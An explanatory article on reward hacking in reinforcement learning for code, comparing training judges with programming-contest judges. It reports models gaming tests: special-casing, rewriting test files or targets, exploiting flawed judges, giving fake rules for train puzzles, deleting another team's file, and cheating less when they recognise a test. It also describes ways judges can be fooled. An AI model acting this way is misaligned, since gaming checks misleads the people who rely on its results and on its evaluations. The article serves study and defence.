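# What Programming Contest Judges Teach About Reward Hacking in Code Reinforcement Learning

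## How a contest judge decides, and how its verdict becomes a reward

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that solve stated problems. The best-known events are the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams. Websites such as Codeforces and Kattis hold contests year-round. Nobody has time to read every program submitted, so an automatic system called the judge runs each one on a set of test inputs and returns a verdict.

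Developers of large language models now use this arrangement for training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. For code, the score usually comes from a judge, and a program that passes the tests earns reward. If the tests are weak, some programs earn reward without solving the problem, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like them. Contest organisers have dealt with weak tests for much longer than AI developers have, and they have developed ways to guard against them.

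### A submission, step by step

Suppose a small contest problem is to print the largest sum of any non-empty run of consecutive entries in a list of whole numbers. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the answer is 5, from the run 4, −1, 2. According to the problem statement, the list has between 1 and 200,000 numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000.

A good solution reads the list once. At each number, it finds the largest sum of a run ending there, which is either the number alone or the number plus the largest sum ending just before it. It keeps the largest of these sums as its answer. A second program, the slow program, adds up every possible run. Its answers are right, but the longest list has about 20 billion runs. A third, the zero-start program, works like the good solution but never lets a sum fall below 0. On the list −3, −1, −2, it prints 0, the sum of an empty run, instead of the correct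 −1.

Before the contest, the problem setters prepare tests and several programs as well as the statement. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for sharing contest problems, requires at least one secret test, an accepted solution by the judges and an input validator. The setters trust this reference solution to be correct and run it on the test inputs to compute the expected answers. The validator checks whether a test input obeys the constraints in the statement; here it would reject an empty list, for which the question has no answer. Another program, the checker, decides whether an output is acceptable for an input. Zlobober's guide for Codeforces problem setters explains that, by convention, the checker reads three files: the input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. For the sum alone, it only has to compare two numbers. If the problem also asked for the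 run itself, the list 1, −1, 1 would have three right answers, and the checker would have to add up whichever run the contestant printed.

Judging follows a fixed order, which Kattis (2017) sets out in a guide for contest teams. The judge first compiles the source code; if that fails or takes more than a minute, the verdict is Compile Error. It then runs the program on the first secret input and saves the output. A program that runs too long gets Time Limit Exceeded. One that crashes, uses too much memory or ends with an error code gets Run Time Error. The judge checks the output only if the program ended cleanly and in time, and incorrect output gets Wrong Answer. The judge runs the program afresh for each test and stops at the first error. A program that passes every test gets Accepted.

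So the zero-start program gets Wrong Answer if some hidden test contains only negative numbers, and Accepted if none does. The slow program fails if some hidden list is long enough.

"Long enough" depends on the time limit, which the Kattis format derives from the setters' own programs. By default, the limit must be at least twice the running time of their slowest accepted solution, and their fastest deliberately slow solution must take at least one and a half times the limit. If the slowest accepted solution to the run-sum problem takes 0.3 seconds, the limit must be at least 0.6 seconds, which is rounded up to 1 second. Any deliberately slow solution in the package must then take at least 1.5 seconds on some test.

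The judge compares outputs strictly. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) treats all runs of spaces and line breaks as equivalent, but a leftover debugging message makes the answer wrong. The notes also guarantee that every test follows the stated format and bounds.

The judge also runs the program in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the program can access. *Judging Notes* from a Japanese regional contest gives typical limits: 2 GB of memory, 64 processes, 8 MB of output, and a ban on opening, creating or writing files. Contestants there see one overall verdict and never learn which input caused it. In the Kattis format, the directory where a submission runs must not contain the test data, except for files that a test deliberately gives the program.

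### From verdict to reward

In training, the contestant's place goes to the policy, the model under training seen as a source of sampled programs. For each problem the training system draws a group of programs from the policy, often 16, and sends each one to the judge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write the usual reward for a program *y* on a problem *x* as

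$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes every test of } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Some teams use other numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, give +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since every program passes on an easy problem. Training therefore compares each program with the others in its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that the developers of the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used, program *i* in a group of *G* programs receives the advantage

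$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The training step then raises the probability of the text of each program with a positive advantage and lowers it for each program with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much one step can gain from changing the probabilities.

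Suppose 4 of 16 programs for the run-sum problem pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Rewards of +1 and −1 give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change of scale. If a share *p* of the group passes, each passing program gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A lone pass among 16 gets about 3.87, more than twice as much as each of four passes, whether or not the program is correct. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a setup for coding agents that does not divide by the standard deviation. Its basic advantage is the reward minus the group mean, so a lone pass gets 0.94 and each of four passes gets 0.75.

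When all 16 programs pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) give this as one likely reason RL added only modestly to their model's scores, because only problems at the edge of the model's ability produce a mix of passes and failures.

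Li and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, partial credit, in which the reward equals the share of tests passed. On three base models, they found no reliable gain over a pass-or-fail reward. With one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, single attempts succeeded 40.9% of the time after training with partial credit and 40.6% after training with pass or fail. With 16 attempts per problem, the rates were 55.6% with partial credit and 57.6% with pass or fail. They attribute the result partly to the share of tests passed being a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. For example, if 19 of 20 tests contain a positive number, the zero-start program earns 0.95 despite a real fault, while an otherwise correct program that prints one stray word earns nothing. Pass or fail remains the standard reward, as *RefineRL* (2026) also describes it, and it makes training depend entirely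 on whether "Accepted" is true.

### How a verdict can be wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a wrong program that the judge passes, and a false reject is a correct one that it fails. The invented figures below describe 1,000 programs for one problem.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 190 | 10 (false rejects) | 200 |
| Wrong programs | 40 (false accepts) | 760 | 800 |
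| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the judge passes, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that the judge fails, here 760 of 800, also 95%. Wang and colleagues interpret a low TPR mainly as a sign of faulty tests and a low TNR as a sign of incomplete ones. Neither rate is enough alone, since a judge that fails every program has a TNR of 100%.

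Precision is the share of passed programs that are correct, and He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, use it to compare test sets. It is the figure closest to the concern about reward, because it gives the share of rewards that went to correct programs. In the table it is 190 of 230, about 83%. Unlike the other two rates, it depends directly on how many of the submitted programs are correct. If that share is *q*,

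$$\text{precision}=\frac{q\cdot\text{TPR}}{q\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-q)(1-\text{TNR})}.$$

Suppose both rates stay at 95%, but the policy faces a harder problem on which only 20 of 1,000 programs are correct. The judge passes 19 correct programs and 49 wrong ones, so precision falls to 28%. A judge that looks accurate can therefore give most of its rewards to wrong programs on the problems where the policy is weakest.

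The TNR has a weakness too, because it depends on which wrong programs someone collected to measure it. Wang and colleagues used submissions by human contestants, whereas He and colleagues also tested programs written by models. A test set that catches the usual human mistakes may catch fewer of the mistakes models make.

Papers use conflicting names for a false accept. Most work on code RL calls it a "false positive", since the judge wrongly gave a positive verdict; *AutoCode* (2025), on preparing contest problems with language models, is an example. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, call it a "false negative". Their usage fits a habit of software testing, where the positive event is an alarm. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a false positive is a test that fails when it should not, so a bug that the tests miss is a negative. The terms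 "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

### Two meanings of "hack"

The word "hack" is even more confusing, because contestants and AI researchers use it for nearly opposite things. A contest hack is a valid test input, written by a rival, that makes a particular submission fail. Codeforces gives contestants points for hacking programs that have already passed its first tests. The list −3, −1, −2 is a contest hack against the zero-start program. Once the organisers add it to the test set, the judge also rejects every later program with the same fault.

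A reward hack is a program or action that earns reward without doing the intended task, such as a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) traces the idea to Amodei and colleagues, whose list of concrete problems in AI safety included agents exploiting loopholes in their objective instead of doing what the designers meant. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a false accept in which the agent actively exploits a leak, and distinguishes it from ordinary bugs that thin tests miss. The distinction affects the choice of remedy but not the advantage calculation, because the zero-start program and the program with stored answers each earn 1.

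Opinion on how well tests resist reward hacking has changed quickly. At the end of 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) preferred rule-based rewards, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". By mid-2026, the Qwen Team called reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective.

### People who submit a few times, and an optimiser that does not stop

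A training judge works much like a contest judge, but a model submits the programs instead of a human contestant. Wang and colleagues built a training judge on 25,000 processor cores. One group of machines runs a program on a single input in isolation, and another passes the output to a checker.

A contestant at the IOI may submit at most 50 programs per problem. At the ICPC, each wrong submission adds 20 penalty minutes if the team later solves the problem, which discourages guessing. Teams can also report a suspected error in the test data, and the judges will look into it, but in training nobody reports that a correct program was rejected.

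Li and colleagues trained for 768 steps, each with 64 problems and 16 programs per problem. That makes 786,432 submissions, or about 220 for each of their 3,521 training problems. But Ficek and colleagues selected their model after only 39 steps of 1,024 programs each. That averages about 14 submissions per training problem, well under the IOI's limit.

Training also differs from a contest because each verdict changes the policy that writes the next submissions, so a habit that earns reward on one problem can turn up in programs for thousands of others. A judge's mistakes do not average out like random noise either. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test set accepts the same wrong program every time the policy produces it. The zero-start program might win one team an undeserved point in a contest, but in training it earns reward at every visit to the problem until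 someone adds a list of negative numbers to the tests.

Validators, checkers, hidden tests and contest hacks were developed for human contestants. Which of them still keep undeserved reward rare when an optimiser submits the code, and which worked only because people make few submissions and are penalised for mistakes?

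## How programs pass without solving the task, and why training spreads them

Every false accept earns the same reward, but wrong programs pass in different ways. Contest organisers mostly deal with programs that people wrote in good faith. A policy in training writes such programs too, but it sometimes writes programs that have no merit except that the judge accepts them. These need different remedies, because an extra test may expose a bug but does little against a program that tampers with the judge.

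### Five kinds of undeserved pass

An honest attempt can contain a bug that no test exposes. For example, the zero-start program for the run-sum problem passes if no test uses a list of only negative numbers.

A correct but slow program can pass because the tests are small. On a list of 1,000 numbers, the slow program for the same problem has only about 500,000 runs to add up, so it can finish within a one-second limit if no test uses a longer list. It still does not solve the problem, because the statement allows lists too long for it to process in time.

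A program can also pass by recognising particular tests and printing stored answers, which programmers call special-casing. Its author only needs to know or guess the tests. If the judge's only tests are the two examples in the problem statement, a program can pass by checking which of the two lists it received and printing the matching number, without adding anything up.

When a problem has several right answers, a wrong output can pass if the checker is careless. In the version of the run-sum problem that asks for the run itself, a careless checker might add up whatever numbers the contestant printed and accept any total at least as large as the jury's, without checking that those numbers appear in the list. A program that printed the number 1,000 two hundred thousand times would pass every test. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a real case from mathematics, where some of the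 checkers were language models that the researchers had trained to judge answers. These checkers were more accurate than general-purpose models on a fixed collection of answers. But when the researchers used them to reward Qwen-2.5-7B, in some training runs the reward drifted away from the score that a stronger model, GPT-4o, gave the same answers.

Finally, a program can interfere with the grading or fetch the answer instead of computing it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a collection of deliberately flawed judges to study this. One of them computes the expected answer from the same input data it passed to the submission. The submission can overwrite that data with a case it can already answer, and the judge then computes the expected answer for that case. Fetching the answer is a form of what the US standards agency NIST calls "solution contamination", in which an agent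 solves an evaluation task with information it was not meant to have. Contest sandboxes exist partly to prevent both interference and fetching, and they need more care when the program comes from a model that can use tools.

### Which of them are reward hacks

Special-casing, fooling the checker and interfering with the grading are reward hacks. A program with an untested bug and a program that is too slow are false accepts but not reward hacks, because both do the intended work and fail on some inputs. Someone who wanted the largest run sum could use the zero-start program on most lists and the slow program on short ones, but the program with stored answers would be useless to them.

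A precise definition is harder to write. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small training environment in which a model must combine numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and can also edit the file that checks the result. They define a reward hack as an attempt that passes the test without solving the puzzle. Taken literally, this definition would include the zero-start program, but it works in their environment because a wrong expression can pass only if the model has changed one of the files.

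Khalifa and colleagues dropped this definition when they moved to ordinary programming problems, because a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug. Instead, they had a language model check each program for values copied from the visible tests or fixed return values that would satisfy only those tests. Its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human readers. EleutherAI had the same difficulty when it measured reward hacking as the difference between the rewards from a flawed judge and a secure one. Many of the apparent reward hacks were genuine attempts with bugs.

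Neither approach requires the model to intend anything. Khalifa and colleagues write, "No hidden agenda is required — only a loophole." UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also defines cheating by rules, saying that a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Defining cheating by rules rather than intent is more practical for training because the reward depends only on the verdict, so two identical programs get the same reward whatever reasoning led to them. Knowing a model's intent may still help predict what it will do on a different task.

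### How a shortcut spreads

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for a problem it cannot yet solve. Seven are genuine attempts that fail, and the eighth passes by printing stored answers. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so GRPO gives the shortcut an advantage of +2.65 and each genuine attempt −0.38. The training step makes the shortcut more likely and all seven genuine attempts less likely, including any that were one line away from a correct solution.

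If four correct programs had also passed, each of the five passing programs would have an advantage of +0.77. The shortcut would then neither gain nor lose relative to the correct programs.

After many such steps the policy may write the shortcut every time. All eight programs then pass, so every advantage is zero and there is no gradient to correct the policy. A correct program among seven shortcuts gets no extra credit, because the shortcuts pass too. By then, even repairing the judge may not help. If the new tests reject all eight shortcuts, the advantages are zero again, and the policy learns nothing from the problem until it happens to write a program that passes. It is therefore better to find a weak test set before the policy settles on a shortcut.

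A simplified model shows when a shortcut gains ground over many steps. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe competing types in a population. Here the types are strategies for writing a program, and each grows or shrinks according to how far its pass rate is above or below the average. If $x_i$ is the share of programs that follow strategy $i$, $r_i$ its pass rate, $\bar r$ the average pass rate and $k$ the speed of learning, then

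$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=k\,x_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The average cancels when one compares two strategies:

$$\frac{x_{\text{shortcut}}(t)}{x_{\text{honest}}(t)}=\frac{x_{\text{shortcut}}(0)}{x_{\text{honest}}(0)}\,e^{k(r_{\text{shortcut}}-r_{\text{honest}})t}.$$

Suppose 1% of the programs initially use a shortcut that always passes, and the other 99% are honest attempts. On a hard problem, where honest attempts pass 5% of the time, the shortcut becomes as common as the honest attempts when $kt$ reaches about 4.8. On an easy problem, where honest attempts pass 95% of the time, this takes 19 times as long, until $kt$ reaches about 92. By then the honest attempts may have improved enough to pass every time, in which case the ratio stops changing. A shortcut that passes less often than the honest attempts becomes rarer from the start.

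So the model predicts that shortcuts will spread mainly on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. But the model leaves out a good deal. The speed $k$ is not constant in GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger when nearly all the programs in a group pass or nearly all fail. A policy can also use different strategies for different problems, solving easy ones honestly and using shortcuts on hard ones.

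### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Some errors favour no strategy in particular. An overloaded machine may time out a correct program, or a fault in the grading software may occasionally record a pass for a program that failed. If errors are random in this way, a correct program earns on average the TPR and a wrong one earns the false-accept rate, which is 1 − TNR. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes whatever both kinds of program earn alike. What remains is the difference

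$$J=\text{TPR}-(1-\text{TNR}),$$

which statisticians call Youden's index.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops a replicator model of training with noisy verdicts and finds that $J$ alone determines whether wrong programs become more or less common. If $J$ is above zero, correct programs spread, and noise mainly slows the process. At zero, the verdicts contain no useful information, and below zero, wrong programs spread. Experiments on programming tasks, with artificial noise added to the verdicts, reproduced the boundary at $J=0$.

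By this measure, a judge with a TPR and a TNR of 95% is very good, with a $J$ of 0.90. Its $J$ is the same on the earlier example of a hard problem, where it passes 19 correct programs and 49 wrong ones. Each correct program has a 95% chance of reward and each wrong one a 5% chance, so over many groups training favors the correct programs. If the errors are random, low precision does not stop the policy from learning.

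Weak tests make a different sort of error, because they accept the same wrong program every time. If the 49 undeserved passes among 980 wrong programs were random, every wrong strategy would pass about 5% of the time. But all 49 could be copies of one shortcut, which would then pass every time, more often than the correct programs do. $J$ starts at 0.90 in both cases, but in the second it falls during training, because the shortcut displaces the other wrong programs and raises the false-accept rate. Once every wrong program is the shortcut, $J$ is −0.05.

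$J$ therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge, so a value measured on old submissions can be out of date by the middle of a training run. Something similar seems to have happened to the checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which did well on a fixed collection of answers but worse on the answers that training produced.

However, an error that a model could learn will not necessarily spread. In the replicator model, a wrong program becomes more common relative to a correct one only if it passes more often. The zero-start program always passes a weak test set, but so does the correct program, so the bug gives it no advantage. A shortcut is more dangerous when it passes and most real attempts to solve the task fail.

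### Two experiments in which shortcuts spread

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound. It must write a short logic program that states the rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary judge runs the program and checks that it gives every train in the puzzle the right label.

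That leaves room for special-casing. A model can list the eastbound trains by name, and the judge accepts the list. Some models did this openly. Others wrote what looks like a general rule, counting a train as eastbound if it had any one of several named cars, but it only works for those trains. To detect both, Helff and colleagues gave the trains and cars new names and ran the same program again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming.

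They tried this on 16 model configurations, giving each one 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The table shows the number of shortcuts for the models they believe had been trained by RL with automatic verdicts. GPT-5 mini appears three times because they ran it with three amounts of reasoning.

| Model | Basic and Easy (500 puzzles) | Medium (250) | Hard (250) | Hard puzzles solved properly |
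|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The other eight models, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without such verdicts, produced no shortcuts.

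About nine in ten of the shortcuts came on Medium and Hard puzzles, which fits the replicator model. But GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500, so the trend depends heavily on one small model. RL with verdicts was not enough by itself to produce shortcuts, since neither size of Olmo 3 produced any. Olmo 3.1, which its developers trained in the same way for longer, produced 13. Helff and colleagues had to presume how developers had trained the closed models, and the models differ in many other ways.

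Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned reward from the ordinary judge, and the other from a judge that renamed the trains before checking. With the ordinary judge, the model's ordinary score and its score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming judge, the gap stayed near zero. This is a single pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but the runs differed only in the judge. Renaming the trains has much the same effect as a fresh hidden test in a contest, because stored answers no longer match.

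Countdown-Code shows how much reward hacking during RL can depend on a model's earlier training data. Each puzzle comes in two files, one with the numbers and the target and another with the test. The model is supposed to fill in an expression, but it can also change the target to a number it has already reached, or rewrite the test so that it always reports success. Khalifa and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the test and meeting a small format requirement, and separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

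Of eight models that went straight into RL, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, although the same loophole was available to them.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions before RL, which is a common practice. They collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were reward hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally rewritten the test when it could not find a solution. After this training, the models still almost never cheated. But once RL began, several learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96% of its attempts. When the researchers removed the reward hacks from the collection and repeated the same RL, that model's cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result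 under any condition.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after seeing the same examples, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples, cheating generally started earlier when a higher share of the examples were reward hacks. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share matters rather than the number. But because the total was fixed, the number rose with the share, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

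The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's reward hacks, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target instead. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the models could not reuse either trick, but they cheated more there too. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs that passed the visible tests, the monitoring model flagged 4% as reward hacks before any of this training and 41% after it.

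The contaminated collection came from a standard filter, which keeps whatever passes the tests. A weak judge can therefore let reward hacks into the examples that a model imitates before RL starts. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) also trained a model on Countdown-Code, and the model quickly learned the exploit when the test was its only source of reward. Adding a second reward for resembling a set of demonstrations kept cheating low, even though 10% of the demonstrations were reward hacks.

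### When a shortcut fails to spread

EleutherAI tried to produce reward hacking through RL and found it difficult. Its collection has about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed judge. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the program. The problem descriptions contain hints that a model could in principle use to work out the flaw.

The researchers worked mainly with the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. They tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, and different mixtures of exploits and training settings. Unless they told the models to look for exploits, reward hacking grew very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the flawed and the secure judge grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from unintentional bugs.

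They then trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

This fits how sampling works, because RL can reinforce a shortcut only after the policy has written it at least once. A strategy used once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts, while one used once in 100 appears in about 8%. A few examples of cheating can therefore make a large difference to later training. EleutherAI's exploits also varied from problem to problem, whereas in Countdown-Code the same edit to the test works every time, so each success there makes the next one more likely.

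The result is only partly reassuring for anyone running a training judge. Even if a policy never exploits a loophole throughout a training run, a different model might, and so might the same model after imitating another model's solutions.

### Habits that spread from one problem to many

RL can spread general habits as well as tricks for a particular judge, even when those habits are not explicitly rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to reproductive success. In a simple version for RL, a trait becomes more common if programs with it tend to have higher advantages than programs without it.

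Suppose that, in the group of eight, the model began two attempts by considering what the tests were likely to check. One of these attempts passed by using the shortcut, and the other failed. Their advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, which average about +1.13, while the other six attempts average −0.38. The training step therefore reinforces the habit of thinking about the tests, even though one of the two attempts that did so failed. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it accompanied high-quality actions and rarer when it accompanied poor ones. A trait that appeared in none of the actions could not spread, which is consistent with EleutherAI's experience.

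*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general account called Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several RL set-ups. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, seeking reward for its own sake. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Unlike a stored answer, which helps on one problem, a habit of looking for weaknesses in the judge can help on every problem whose judge has one.

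If this is right, a large collection of contest problems with many different weak test sets could be worse than its average error rate suggests, because the policy would have more chances to learn the general habit. The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined four stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Each version was taught what its grader favored and what another authority, such as users or the law, favored. Later versions followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the finding with published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RL, but did not find the effect. This small replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that RL with automatic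 verdicts need not produce reward-seeking.

### How often current models cheat

Finished models now differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% and that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

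These figures cover more than programs that fool a judge. According to Faisal, Gray Swan also counts agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that cross a boundary they should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates also don't measure how often each model received undeserved reward during training, since developers can also reduce cheating by other means.

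A model may also cheat less when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When a line was added identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls these quick experiments tentative, but they give a reason to treat a low cheating rate on a recognisable test as a lower bound on how often the model cheats elsewhere.

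## How weak test sets are, and what coverage and mutation scores miss

Any finite test set accepts some wrong programs, because someone who knows the tests can always write a program that stores their answers. Whether a test set is good enough therefore depends on which wrong programs it should catch. Software engineers call this test adequacy. A test set *T* is adequate for a class of programs *F* if every program in *F* that fails on some valid input also fails on at least one input in *T*.

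In the run-sum problem, the single list −3, −1, −2 is adequate if *F* contains only the good solution and the zero-start program. If *F* also contains the slow program, *T* must also include a list long enough to make that program exceed the time limit. If *F* contains every possible program, *T* must contain every valid input, and there are $2001^{200{,}000}$ lists of the maximum length alone.

A training judge needs tests that are adequate for the programs the policy will write. Nobody can list those programs in advance, and they change during training, so engineers usually use measures they can compute from the tests and a single program, most often coverage and the mutation score.

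### Coverage and mutants on a ten-line program

Here is the good solution to the run-sum problem in Python. It starts `best` at −1000 because no list can have a lower answer.

```python
best = -1000
run = 0
for x in numbers:
    if run > 0:
        run = run + x
    else:
        run = x
    if run > best:
        best = run
print(best)
```

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of `if` outcomes, counting true and false separately, that occur in at least one test. When this program runs on the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, every line runs and each `if` is true at least once and false at least once, so this one test gives full line and branch coverage.

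Changing the first line to `best = 0` makes the program print the same output as the zero-start program on every list. The same test also fully covers this version, which correctly prints 5. A thousand more tests would not expose the fault if each list contained a positive number.

Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't catch a bug in a line they never run. Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020), in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, give the example of an absolute-value function that wrongly returns negative numbers unchanged. It gets full marks if the only test uses 42. Two other test sets have full coverage but give it 66.7% and 33.3% of the marks, because they contain different proportions of negative numbers. This is another reason to distrust a reward equal to the share of tests passed.

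Mutation analysis checks the tests more directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original. Researchers have studied the idea since the 1970s, and a survey by Jia and Harman (2011) drew on more than 390 papers.

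The table shows five mutants of the run-sum program.

| Change | Output on 3, −5, 4, −1, 2 | Lists that kill the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `run + x` becomes `run - x` | 8 (killed) | this one, among others |
| `best = -1000` becomes `best = 0` | 5 (survives) | any list with only negative numbers |
| `run = 0` becomes `run = 1` | 5 (survives) | any list with a best run that starts at the first number |
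| `best = -1000` becomes `best = -999` | 5 (survives) | any list in which every number is −1,000 |
| `run > best` becomes `run >= best` | 5 (survives) | none (equivalent) |

The test that gave full coverage kills only one of the four mutants that a test could kill, a score of 25%. The three survivors point to a missing test, a list containing only the number −1,000, which kills them all and also exposes the zero-start program.

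No algorithm can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent, so researchers use shortcuts. Clegg and colleagues excluded every mutant that none of their tests detected. This rule would discard the `best = 0` mutant along with the harmless one if every available test list contained a positive number.

The two tests now have a perfect score on these mutants, although they contain only six numbers in total. A full mutation tool would make more mutants, and killing those would take a few more short lists. The slow program would still pass, because killing the mutants doesn't require a long list.

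Tests can miss an integer overflow in the same way. Under the original statement, the largest possible sum is 200 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer. If the statement allowed numbers up to a million, the largest sum would be 200 billion, far more than the roughly 2.1 billion a 32-bit integer can hold. A C++ program with 32-bit sums would then be wrong, but tests with short lists would not reveal it. Mutation testing requires a large sum only if one of the tool's operators, its rules for changing the program, produces a fault that a large sum exposes. An operator that changes a variable's type would do this, but many tools lack one.

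A program that stores the answers to the two tests also passes, and it resembles none of the mutants. If it looks up each input in a table, the tests run every line, and changing any entry makes a test fail. Its own code therefore gets full coverage and a perfect mutation score, although the program solves the problem for only those two lists.

### What a contest site accepted

*Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) measured how often wrong programs pass real contest tests. It found 3,440 wrong solutions among 541,552 that the contest site had accepted, and 43.4% of the 939 problems had at least one.

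They published the wrong programs, with inputs that expose them, as a dataset called *TrickyBugs* (2023). Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) explain how they found these programs in a paper also called *TrickyBugs*. The solutions came from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, mostly from 2016 to 2021. For each problem, the researchers wrote a generator by hand and used it to draw 100 random valid inputs. They ran all the accepted programs on each input. Where the outputs differed, they took the most common one as correct and counted every program that printed something else as wrong. This method fails when an input has several right answers, so they dropped 48 problems and kept 891.

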